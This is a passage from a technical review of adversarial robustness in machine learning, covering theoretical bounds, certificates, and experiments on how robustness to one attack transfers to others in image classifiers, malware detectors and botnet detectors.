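Classifier B shows how loose the bound can be. If the score is the only feature, σ is 1, and for the logistic loss ρ is also 1. Suppose the developer trained B against the per-feature attack, but the attacker can now use either attack. B's worst score falls from 0.7 to −1.2, and its loss rises by 1.06, from 0.40 to 1.46. But the scores of two altered copies of the file can differ by 4, because the attacker can move one up by 2 and the other down by 2, so the bound on the increase is 4. B misses the file when its loss is above 0.69, so the bound would have to be below 0.29 to guarantee that B still flags the file.

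The second attack adds nothing for A, because the per-feature attack is already the worst one for A, yet the bound allows an increase of 2. Dai and colleagues also give a tighter version, which replaces the variation with the largest distance in feature space from any point in *T* to its nearest point in *S*. This comes to 1.9 for B and 0 for A.

Both versions require knowledge of *T*, which the developer doesn't have. Dai and colleagues address this with an expansion function, a rule that converts variation over *S* into an upper limit on variation over *T* and holds for every feature extractor the developer might train. They proved that such a function exists for linear extractors whose weights meet a certain condition, when the training and new attacks are both norm-bounded. For the two classifiers, their formula multiplies variation over *S* by 20. This gives B, with a variation of 0.2,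 a limit of 4, which equals its true variation over *T*. A's variation of 2.0 gives a limit of 40, although its true variation over *T* is also 2.0. B has the lower variation over *S* but fails against the new attack, so low variation over *S* is reassuring only if the multiplier is also small.

If the developer trains without attacks, every model has a source variation of zero, however much an attacker can disturb its features, so no expansion function exists in general.

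Dai and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, adversarial training with variation regularization. It adds a second term to the usual worst-case loss:

$$\min_f\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\right]$$

To estimate the second term, the program starts two copies of an input at random points in *S* and uses PGD to increase the distance between their features. Training then penalises that distance, weighted by λ. The method needs no examples from *T*, but it takes more computation and, combined with ordinary adversarial training, lowers accuracy on clean images.

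Its justification depends on an expansion function, and Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether one exists for neural networks. They measured variation on 315 saved versions of an image network for each of two training attacks, and in every pairing a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This result is encouraging for networks of that design but doesn't prove anything about other designs.

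They also used those slopes to predict the loss on new attacks and compared the predictions with measurements. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, doubling the per-pixel limit gave a predicted loss of 12.85 and a measured loss of 2.44. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, so the prediction rules out very little. With variation regularization, the figures were closer, at 3.64 predicted and 1.76 measured. In two of the twelve comparisons, the measured loss was higher than the prediction (1.93 against 1.91, and 1.51 against 1.16). This can't happen with a true upper bound, so the predictions are estimates rather than guarantees.

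The bound is therefore informative when the model's features vary little across the new attack's perturbations and its loss on the training attack is low. If the features can vary a lot, the bound still holds but is too high to be useful.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that a model's answer stays the same for every change in a stated set around a particular input. It therefore rules out any adversarial example within that set, whereas a PGD search can miss ones that exist.

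Randomized smoothing is a way of getting certificates for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and return the class that the network chooses most often. (This σ has nothing to do with the one in the variation bound.) If the network picks the top class with probability at least *p*ᴬ and any other class with probability at most *p*ᴮ, the smoothed answer can't change for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

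$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a top class at 90% and a runner-up at 10%, *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The program estimates the probabilities from samples, so the certificate carries a small, adjustable chance of error.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed network classified 67% of clean images correctly. For 49% of images, it was both correct and certified against changes of length up to 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For changes of length up to 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%.

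The formula uses only the two probabilities and assumes nothing else about the network. Cohen and colleagues proved that this information is not enough to certify anything larger than this Euclidean ball. For every perturbation longer than *R*, some network with the same probabilities would change its answer. The network in use may not be one that changes, so an attack beyond *R* might still fail.

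The shape of the ball matters as much as its size. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.64 permits less than half of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Suppose instead that a slight shift of the image changes 1,000 of those values by 0.5 each, on a scale of 0 to 1. That change has a length of nearly 16, so the certificate wouldn't cover it, even though a person would hardly notice the shift.

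The weights of classifiers A and B have the same Euclidean length, so both have a certified radius of exactly 0.8 for the hostile file. A buyer who compared only those certificates would think the classifiers equally secure, even though each fails an attack that the other resists.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security. It notes that geometric attacks such as rotation are unlikely to fall within the usual certified sets. Its main objection, which also applies inside those sets, is that a certificate shows that the model's answer is stable, but not that the answer is correct or the input is clean. An adversarial example can itself be certified, and so can every input to a classifier that always gives the same answer. The paper adds that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search.

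*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification. It treats resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and argues that certification ends the cycle in which stronger attacks break each new defence. Both positions are reasonable, and a certificate does end that cycle for the changes it covers. But an attacker can respond with a change the certificate doesn't cover, and the developer then has no proof that the model will resist that change.

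### Known, random and listed perturbation sets

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, studied how many training examples a learner needs if its classifier must withstand every change in a perturbation set. They found that, in the worst case, it needs no more examples than an ordinary learner does, up to a constant factor. This holds for every perturbation set, including a union of many kinds of attack, as long as the learner knows the set.

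The result depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose some classifier in the family labels every training example correctly under every allowed change. If the learner leaves out each example in turn, trains on the rest and tests on the one left out, it makes at most 60 mistakes per unit of VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 10 and 60,000 examples, it makes at most 600 mistakes, or 1%. The VC dimension of a large neural network can run into the millions, and the limit on mistakes is then larger than the number of examples in most datasets, so it guarantees nothing.

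The learner in the proof trains many models on random subsets of the data and takes a vote. Each model must minimise the worst-case loss exactly, which PGD doesn't achieve for deep networks. The theorem therefore covers how much data is needed, but not how much computation.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's result also doesn't contradict Tramèr and Boneh's. When no classifier in the family withstands all the attacks, they guarantee only a result close to the best available. On the data in Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem, the best available result is no better than guessing.

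Some guarantees do extend to changes that the developer can't describe exactly, if those changes are random. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) relates the probability of a failure under an unknown distribution of changes, *D*, to its probability under a reference distribution, *u*, that the developer can test:

$$P_D(\text{failure})\;\le\;C\,V_B\,P_u(\text{failure})+\epsilon_B$$

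In the simplest case, the reference spreads changes evenly over a box of volume *V*ᴮ. *C* then limits how heavily the real changes can concentrate at any point in the box, and the last term is the probability that they fall outside it. If *C* times *V*ᴮ is 5, the tested failure rate is 0.1%, and 0.2% of real changes fall outside the box, then the real failure rate is at most 0.7%. An attacker who finds one failing change can use it every time, which concentrates the changes more heavily than any moderate value of *C* permits. The guarantee therefore suits typing errors much better than attacks.

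*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) covers the case where an adversary alters the inputs and the learner isn't told the true perturbation set. In each round, the learner receives an altered input, predicts its label, and is then given the clean input and the correct label. It has only a finite list of candidate perturbation sets that includes the true one. The bounds for this case grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 1,000 candidates to a million only doubles that term.

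This is a good argument for a long list, at least where mistakes do little harm. The learner has to make some errors in use before it can rule candidates out, and someone has to give it the correct answer each time. Users of a spam filter do this when they report messages, but the operators of an identity check may never find out which impostors it let in.

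## Experiments on image classifiers

Theory does not determine how much robustness to one attack transfers to others on real data. Image classifiers are convenient for measuring this because software can attack the same picture in many ways and a person can easily check that the correct label hasn't changed.

In the basic experiment, researchers train several copies of one network, each against a different attack, and test every copy against every attack. If robustness transfers well, a copy should resist attacks it wasn't trained on. Researchers also train one copy on all the attacks together to measure how well a single network can resist them when its training includes every attack.

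### One attack in training, several in testing

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a standard image network. Their L∞ attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their L2 attack could make any change with a Euclidean length of up to 1. The third attack, StAdv, bends the picture slightly by shifting pixels small distances, and they kept its original limit. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

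| Attacks in training | Clean images | L∞ | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| All | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 |

The "all" network also trained on a fourth attack, which changes colours. Its training minimised the largest of the four losses.

Robustness transferred very unevenly between attacks. The L2-trained network kept 39.5% accuracy under the L∞ attack, fairly close to the L∞-trained network's 49.0%, but the L∞-trained network kept only 19.2% under the L2 attack. Neither did well against StAdv, and training on StAdv gave almost no protection against the other two attacks.

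Some of this probably comes from how the perturbation sets overlap. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. An L2 attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by about 4.6/255, which is well within the L∞ limit. The attacker could also change just 100 values by about 25/255 each, and L∞ training never includes changes that large. An L∞ attack that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.74, which exceeds the L2 limit. The overlap makes some transfer plausible, but it doesn't explain why transfer was so much better in one direction.

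The all-attack network trailed the specialists on their own attacks by 23, 17 and 14 percentage points. But it did better than they did when the attacker could pick any of the four attacks for each image. Laidlaw and colleagues call accuracy in this test union accuracy. It was 21.4% for the all-attack network, 4.0% for the L2-trained network, 1.0% for the L∞-trained network and 0% for the StAdv-trained network. Union accuracy is more relevant for a security-critical model, since attackers don't have to use the attack that the developer prepared for.

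How a developer combines the attacks also matters. Picking one at random for each update takes less compute than averaging the loss over all four, but it gave a union accuracy of only 0.7%, compared with 14.7% for averaging. The network trained with random picks scored 1.2% against StAdv, even though StAdv was on its training list.

The pattern was similar on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. The L∞-trained network scored 55.7% under L∞ and 3.7% under L2, while the L2-trained network scored 46.1% under L∞ and 22.8% under StAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues set the attack limits so that people noticed the different attacks about equally often, so the uneven transfer is unlikely to come just from one attack having a much looser limit than another.

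### Attacks reserved for testing

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of unforeseen attacks, and asked other researchers not to train on them. The 2019 version had six attacks. One limits the total change to the pixels, one warps the image and one alters its compressed JPEG form. The other three cover parts of the image with fog, snow or a textured pattern, which the attack program adjusts to mislead the classifier as much as possible.

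Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares a model *M* with the best that adversarial training on the same attack achieved. For each attack *A*, it uses six sizes ε₁ to ε₆:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that a network trained on that attack reached. If a model's six accuracies add up to 240 and those of the specially trained networks add up to 400, the model scores 60. The benchmark's overall score is the average over the six attacks.

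Testing at six distortion sizes avoids the misleading results that a single size can give. In one experiment, a network trained against L2 attacks appeared to resist image warping when the distortions were small, but larger distortions showed that its robustness hadn't transferred.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks and found that L∞ training with too high a limit could make a network less robust to other attacks. When they raised the limit from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score on the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have picked the network that did worse, on average, against the unforeseen attacks.

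Training on L2 attacks gave the highest average score of any single attack, 50.7, compared with 14.0 for a conventionally trained network. It helped against warping, snow and textured patterns, which look nothing like L2 changes, but did little against fog. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training doubled the computation and raised the average only to 50.9. Networks trained on the test attacks themselves scored above 80 on those attacks, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

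AugMix, a training method that mixes random distortions of each image and uses no adversarial examples, raised a ResNet-50's average from 13.2 to 23.2. It gave much less protection than L2 training, but it slightly raised accuracy on clean images, from 94.2% to 95.1%.

### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

These experiments can overestimate a model's robustness if the attacks used in testing are too weak to find adversarial examples within the perturbation limit. Attacks often miss these examples because of gradient masking, in which the gradients near an input no longer point towards the changes that would fool the model.

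A malware detector might read a single feature *x* and compute the score 2*x* − 0.6. A hostile file with *x* = 0.5 scores 0.4, so the detector flags it. If the attacker can change *x* by 0.3, FGSM lowers it to 0.2, because the score rises with *x*. The score falls to −0.2 and the file gets through.

Now suppose training puts a small kink in the detector's score. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the score falls slightly as the feature rises, and elsewhere it is unchanged. FGSM measures the slope at 0.5, moves the wrong way and lands at 0.8, where the score is 1.0. The detector now passes an FGSM test, but a file at 0.2 still gets through. An attacker could find that point by starting the search from a random place such as 0.4, or by attacking the original detector and reusing the result.

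Training on one-step attacks can reward a network for developing kinks in its loss surface, because the kinks weaken the attack and so lower the training loss. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem when they developed ensemble adversarial training. Networks trained on one-step attacks remained vulnerable to examples made for undefended networks, and to a one-step attack that started from a random point near the original image.

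Their method also uses examples made for fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken these examples by changing its own gradients. In the example above, the file at 0.2 would stay in the training data, and the kink wouldn't lower the loss on it.

Ensemble adversarial training worked well against attacks transferred from other networks. One ImageNet model trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences. But researchers later developed attacks that transferred better, which lowered the accuracy of these models.

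Masking can also appear suddenly. A network trained on FGSM may gain real robustness for a while, and then its accuracy against PGD drops to about zero within a few passes through the data. Its accuracy against FGSM stays high, so a developer who monitors only the training attack won't notice the drop. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this problem catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better than Free*.

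Wong and colleagues showed that one-step training can still work with a random starting point, a suitable step size and regular checks against PGD. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept about 45% accuracy against PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. One-step training is therefore a reasonable way to save computation, as long as the developer uses a stronger attack to decide when to stop training.

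A newer experiment shows that accuracy can be much lower under a many-step attack than under a one-step attack. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, trained a network on FGSM examples to repair images before they reach a classifier. The simplest version of their system, which hides random patches of the image before repairing it, had an accuracy of 92.0% under FGSM and 36.7% under PGD with 20 steps. Adding noise before the repair shrank the gap to about five points, with 89.8% under FGSM and 84.6% under PGD. Training on a one-step attack therefore doesn't always make a model look more robust than it is, but an FGSM score alone isn't enough to tell whether it has.

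### Re-tests of published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise misleading. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that didn't rely on such gradients.

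The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. If a defence processed the image with an operation that had no useful gradient, they replaced that operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If it altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The original tests omitted these adjustments, so they measured only how well each defence blocked a standard attack program.

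Adapting an attack to each model takes skill and time, so researchers also wanted a strong test that they could run unchanged on any model. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 for this purpose. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD, one of which aims at particular wrong labels. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square, doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

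AutoAttack is now a common standard, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it for the L∞ and L2 figures in the table above. It makes a score within a chosen perturbation set much more credible, but it doesn't search outside that set. The L∞-trained network in the table kept 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 4.8% under StAdv. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly notes that work on attacks and defences has mostly concerned small, norm-bounded changes. Developers still need adaptive attacks for unusual defences, because AutoAttack uses the same four methods on every model.

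### Methods meant to widen transfer

Training on the union of several perturbation sets is the most direct way to cover more attacks. Maini, Wong and Kolter introduced a version called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, the attack tries one move for each type of limit (L∞, L2 and L1, which limits the total change) and keeps the move that raises the loss most. A single attack can therefore switch types between steps, though each step takes more computation. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) still includes an MSD-trained network among the robust models it tests.

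Union training helps against the attacks in the union but may do little against others. The all-attack network of Laidlaw and colleagues had 1.1% accuracy under the strongest attack in their paper, which it had not been trained on. The computation required is also a problem. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that it is often hard to make a network trained from scratch equally robust to many attacks, and that developers commonly fine-tune an existing model to save computation.

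Laidlaw and colleagues tried to avoid listing attacks. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), aims to cover every change that a person would hardly notice. To measure how different two images look, PAT runs both through a neural network, rescales the internal activations and computes the Euclidean distance between them. Training then uses the ordinary min-max objective, with all images within a certain perceptual distance of the original as the perturbation set. In a study with about 14,000 human judgements, this distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed an attack.

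PAT performed better than the all-attack network on L∞, L2, StAdv and colour attacks together, although its training did not explicitly include any of them. It also took about a quarter of the time to train, because it ran one attack instead of four. The version that measured distance with AlexNet, an older image network, had a union accuracy of 27.8%, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 71.6%.

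It is debatable whether this counts as robustness to unforeseen attacks. Dai and colleagues point out that the perceptual perturbation set contains a large part of the other attacks, so PAT trains on many similar changes without using those attack algorithms. The result is good evidence for choosing a broader perturbation set, but weaker evidence that robustness extends to changes outside the set, which could include a visible sticker on an object.

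PAT was also vulnerable to attacks inside its own perturbation set. The AlexNet version was trained with a perceptual limit of 1, but a stronger perceptual attack, LPA, reduced its accuracy to 9.8% with a limit of only 0.5. This may be partly because training used a faster, less thorough version of LPA.

Variation regularization penalises a network when its features differ too much between two altered copies of an image. It can be added to ordinary training or to PAT. Dai and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a smaller network. Adding it to L2 training raised accuracy against the worse of the training attack and StAdv from 0.8% to 34.4%, and lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 85.2%. Adding it to L∞ training raised accuracy under the worst of all the attacks tested from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered clean accuracy by ten points to 72.9%. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from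 2.4% to 3.5%.

Adding the same penalty to PAT worked better. Union accuracy rose by only one point, but accuracy under LPA rose from 9.8% to 30.8% and clean accuracy didn't fall. The penalty still slows training.

AToP leaves the classifier unchanged. It adds noise to an image and hides random patches, then uses a generative model called a purifier to reconstruct the image for the classifier. The noise and hidden patches are meant to destroy adversarial changes of any kind. Adversarial training adjusts the purifier so that the classifier labels the reconstructed images correctly.

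The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 and the same L∞, L2 and StAdv limits as before. "Union" is the percentage of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack (L∞, L2, StAdv and the colour attack).

| Method | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, distance measured by the classifier itself | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
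| PAT, distance measured by AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| PAT with AlexNet and variation regularization | 72.5 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| AToP | 89.1 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 56.4 | Not reported | Not reported |

AToP has by far the highest L∞ and L2 scores, and its purifier was trained only on FGSM examples. Some of its robustness to L∞ attacks transferred to L2 attacks. In a separate test with a larger classifier and an L2 limit of 0.5, adversarially training the purifier raised accuracy from 63.7% to 80.5% under L2 attacks and from 59.6% to 72.9% under L∞ attacks.

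Much of the benefit may come from purification itself. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, DiffPure, a purifier without this adversarial training, scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the three attacks, each within three points of AToP. Those differences are smaller than the margin of error on AToP's scores, which is about four points either way because Lin and colleagues tested AToP on only 512 images.

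Purifiers are also hard to attack properly because they combine random changes with a generative model. Lin and colleagues averaged over random draws and, in some tests, used an approximate gradient for the purifier. These precautions are sensible, but the history of re-tests is a good reason to treat these scores as less certain than those for an ordinary network.

The computing time depends on the purifier. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning took 62 seconds with the type of generative model that Lin and colleagues chose, and 144 minutes with a diffusion model. The system also has to run the purifier on every image it classifies.

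### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on pretrained models takes a network already trained on a large image collection and uses adversarial training to adapt it to a new task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 such networks on six small datasets. The researchers trained each one on L∞ attacks with a limit of 4/255, using two kinds of loss and three amounts of fine-tuning. They tested the 1,440 resulting models on clean images, on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and on 11 common types of image damage, such as blur and snow.

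The best combination was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, with pretraining on a large labelled collection. Its accuracies on five kinds of test across six datasets add up to 19.79 out of a possible 30, an average of 66%. On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best models stayed above 80% on all five kinds of test. These scores are high for the field, but they aren't directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 results above, which used different images and twice the L∞ limit.

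Models that did well on one test also tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between rankings on different tests was 0.85 for the largest networks and 0.61 for the smallest. This is encouraging, although one of the five tests used clean images and another used the training attack. A network that is better at recognising objects in general might rank highly on every test, and the rankings could correlate strongly even if every model lost a lot of accuracy under a new attack.

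The best results came from updating the whole network for 50 passes through the data, which gave a total score 61% higher than the best result after five passes. Networks pretrained with adversarial training did best when fine-tuning was short or changed only the final layer, but they lost that advantage with longer fine-tuning.

Models trained on attacks of one size can also remain vulnerable to larger ones. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on L∞ attacks with a limit of 2/255. It classified 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks at that limit and 28.7% at 8/255. Training at 8/255 instead raised accuracy at 8/255 to 43.1%, but lowered it to 75.8% at 2/255 and from 91.1% to 84.1% on clean images. As theory predicts, robustness carried over well to a smaller set of perturbations contained in the one used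 for training, but much less well to a larger set.

Their own network, trained on attacks of several sizes, takes the expected attack size as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to match. On CIFAR-10 it scored 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255, so one network did about as well as several specialists, with 4.6% more parameters. The method was less successful with a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, scoring 21.8% at 8/255 compared with the specialist's 39.6%. The scores under attack all come from 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. The method covers different sizes of only one kind of attack, and the operator of a real system may not know what size to expect.

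Neither of these papers includes an optimised spatial attack like StAdv, and the largest networks in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* have about 90 million parameters. The papers therefore give little evidence of how substantially larger vision models would handle a new kind of attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks larger adversarially trained ImageNet models, such as ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which takes its models from that ranking, describes it as based on AutoAttack accuracy under L∞ changes of 4/255. A buyer would need to test separately how one of these models responds to warped images or adversarial fog.

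## Experiments on malware detectors, intrusion detectors and Go programs

A limit on the size of each numerical change suits photographs better than programs, network traffic or games. A changed malware file must still run, network traffic must obey its protocol, and a Go player must make legal moves. A numerical limit does not enforce these rules, and it also excludes large changes that are easy for the attacker to make, such as adding a block of harmless code.

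### Feature-space and problem-space attacks

Many detectors take as input a list of numbers, called features, that software computes from a file or a recording of network traffic. A feature-space attack changes these numbers directly. A problem-space attack changes the file or traffic itself, and the software then computes the features from the changed version.

Suppose a detector looks for traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Its features are the total number of bytes, the number of connections and the average number of bytes per connection. It computes a score of 0.1 × connections + 0.01 × average bytes per connection − 4.5 and flags any traffic with a positive score. A botnet that sends 6,000 bytes over 20 connections averages 300 bytes per connection, so it scores 2 + 3 − 4.5 = 0.5 and the detector flags it.

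A feature-space attack can lower the average to 200 without changing the other features. The score falls to −0.5, but no such traffic can exist, because 20 connections that average 200 bytes carry 4,000 bytes, not 6,000. An attacker who has to send all 6,000 could open 30 connections instead, but the score is then 3 + 2 − 4.5 = 0.5. However the attacker divides up the 6,000 bytes, the score never falls below 0.4, so the detector is safe from this attacker even though it fails the feature-space test.

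Researchers usually can't turn a changed list of features back into a working program, a difficulty they call the inverse mapping problem. Park (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, pointed out that many proposed attacks on malware detectors produced only a list of features, not a runnable program. A constrained feature-space attack is a compromise that changes the feature values but keeps to known rules, such as the one linking bytes, connections and averages.

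Realistic attacks take much longer to run than unrealistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that PGD in feature space took 0.002 seconds to make one malware example, while an attack that rewrote the file and checked that it still ran took 45 seconds. Adversarial training needs thousands of examples, so developers have a strong reason to use the faster, unrealistic attacks.

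### Training on working malware

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that adversarial training was the only tested defence that gave significant robustness, and that it worked best against the attacks used in training. Lucas, Pai and colleagues found in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023) that training on some attacks can also increase robustness to others.

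Lucas and colleagues worked with MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. They used three attacks designed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. One replaces instructions with equivalent ones, another moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends bytes to the end of the file. They also trained a network on "greedy" changes, which overwrite the most influential bytes and break the program.

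They attacked each network with full knowledge of its weights, using 100 malicious programs that were not in its training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that got a program past the detector. The last column gives the percentage of ordinary malware that the network detected when it raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files.

| Attack in training | Moving code | Replacing instructions | Appending bytes | Ordinary malware detected |
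|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 26 | 84 | 96 |
| Moving code | 14 | 15 | 65 | 95 |
| Replacing instructions | 81 | 10 | 83 | 95 |
| Appending bytes | 66 | 16 | 30 | 90 |
| Greedy changes | 67 | 22 | 54 | 86 |
| All three attacks | 14 | 13 | 21 | 91 |

(The rows for moving code and replacing instructions average several networks that trained on stronger or weaker versions of the attack.)

Protection transferred as unevenly between these attacks as it did between image attacks. Training on moved code protected against replaced instructions almost as well as training on replaced instructions did, but the reverse wasn't true. Lucas and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared techniques. Moving code and appending bytes both insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the network. In line with this, training on a version of the code-moving attack that made one pass through the program lowered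 the success rate of the byte-appending attack only from 84% to 79%. Training on a ten-pass version, which optimises the inserted bytes further, lowered it to 55%.

Training on random changes was much less effective than training on attacks. Moving code at random during training lowered the success rate of the code-moving attack from 90% to 78%, while training on a guided version lowered it to 13%.

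A broader training list could also weaken the detector. The network in the table trained on files that grew by at most 1% through appended bytes. When the researchers added growth of 3% and 5% to the training, the network detected only 17% of ordinary malware, and all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time. Broader training didn't cause this problem with the attack that moves code. Across all three sizes, that attack succeeded 20% of the time against a network trained with growth of only 1%, compared with 16% against a network trained on all three.

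The last row of the table is encouraging for a developer who knows all three attacks in advance. Lucas and colleagues also tested the network in that row on a kind of attack it had not been trained on, changes to the file's structure such as renamed or added sections. It detected 49% of the altered programs, compared with 23% for the original network. Training on three attacks therefore helped against a fourth kind, but about half of the altered programs still got through. The test used 100 programs, so the margin of error on the 49% is about ten percentage points either way. Some of these changes occasionally broke the program, so not every program that escaped detection would have been useful to an attacker.

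At the original speed of the instruction-replacing attack, one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. The researchers limited the attack to a few passes, made the code faster and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes, which cut this to between one and ten days. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is also about this computing time.

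### When unrealistic examples are enough

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether developers could avoid this computation by training on unrealistic examples, which are quicker to generate. They compared training on realistic and unrealistic examples in three fields and tested every model against a realistic attack.

For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack, PGD, changed features freely, while the realistic one, FENCE, kept to the rules of network traffic. For Windows malware, the unrealistic attack was again PGD, and the realistic one, AIMED, altered the files and ran them to check that they still worked. The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack, in per cent.

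| Data | Conventional training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News articles | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

(Parts of the paper's text give slightly lower figures for the hardened botnet detectors.)

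The unrealistic examples worked perfectly for botnets, helped a little with text and did almost nothing for malware. Using four times as many misspelled sentences brought no further gain, and neither did increasing the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000. For malware, a feature-space attack constrained to follow known rules of the Windows file format was no better than PGD.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how the attacks moved each example in feature space. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE pushed examples in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Both relied most on the same feature, a count of bytes sent through one network port. In the malware data, the similarity was only 0.39, and AIMED moved examples about 2,000 times as far as PGD. AIMED changed many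 features describing the system functions a program imports, whereas the constrained attack changed almost nothing but byte frequencies.

This fits the theoretical result that robustness to the set of perturbations used in training carries over to any subset of it. During botnet training, PGD and FENCE had the same distance limit, but FENCE also had to obey the traffic rules, so PGD could in principle make any change FENCE could. AIMED's changes, by contrast, were far outside the region PGD explored. An unrealistic set of perturbations can therefore be good enough for training if it includes the realistic ones.

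The misspelled sentences are a less clear case. They moved about as far as the synonym examples and in much the same direction (0.89 and 0.92 on the two datasets measured), but they were bunched together, so they left more of the vulnerable region uncovered. Training on one synonym attack did protect against another, raising robust accuracy against the second attack from 18.5% to 45.0% on the tweets.

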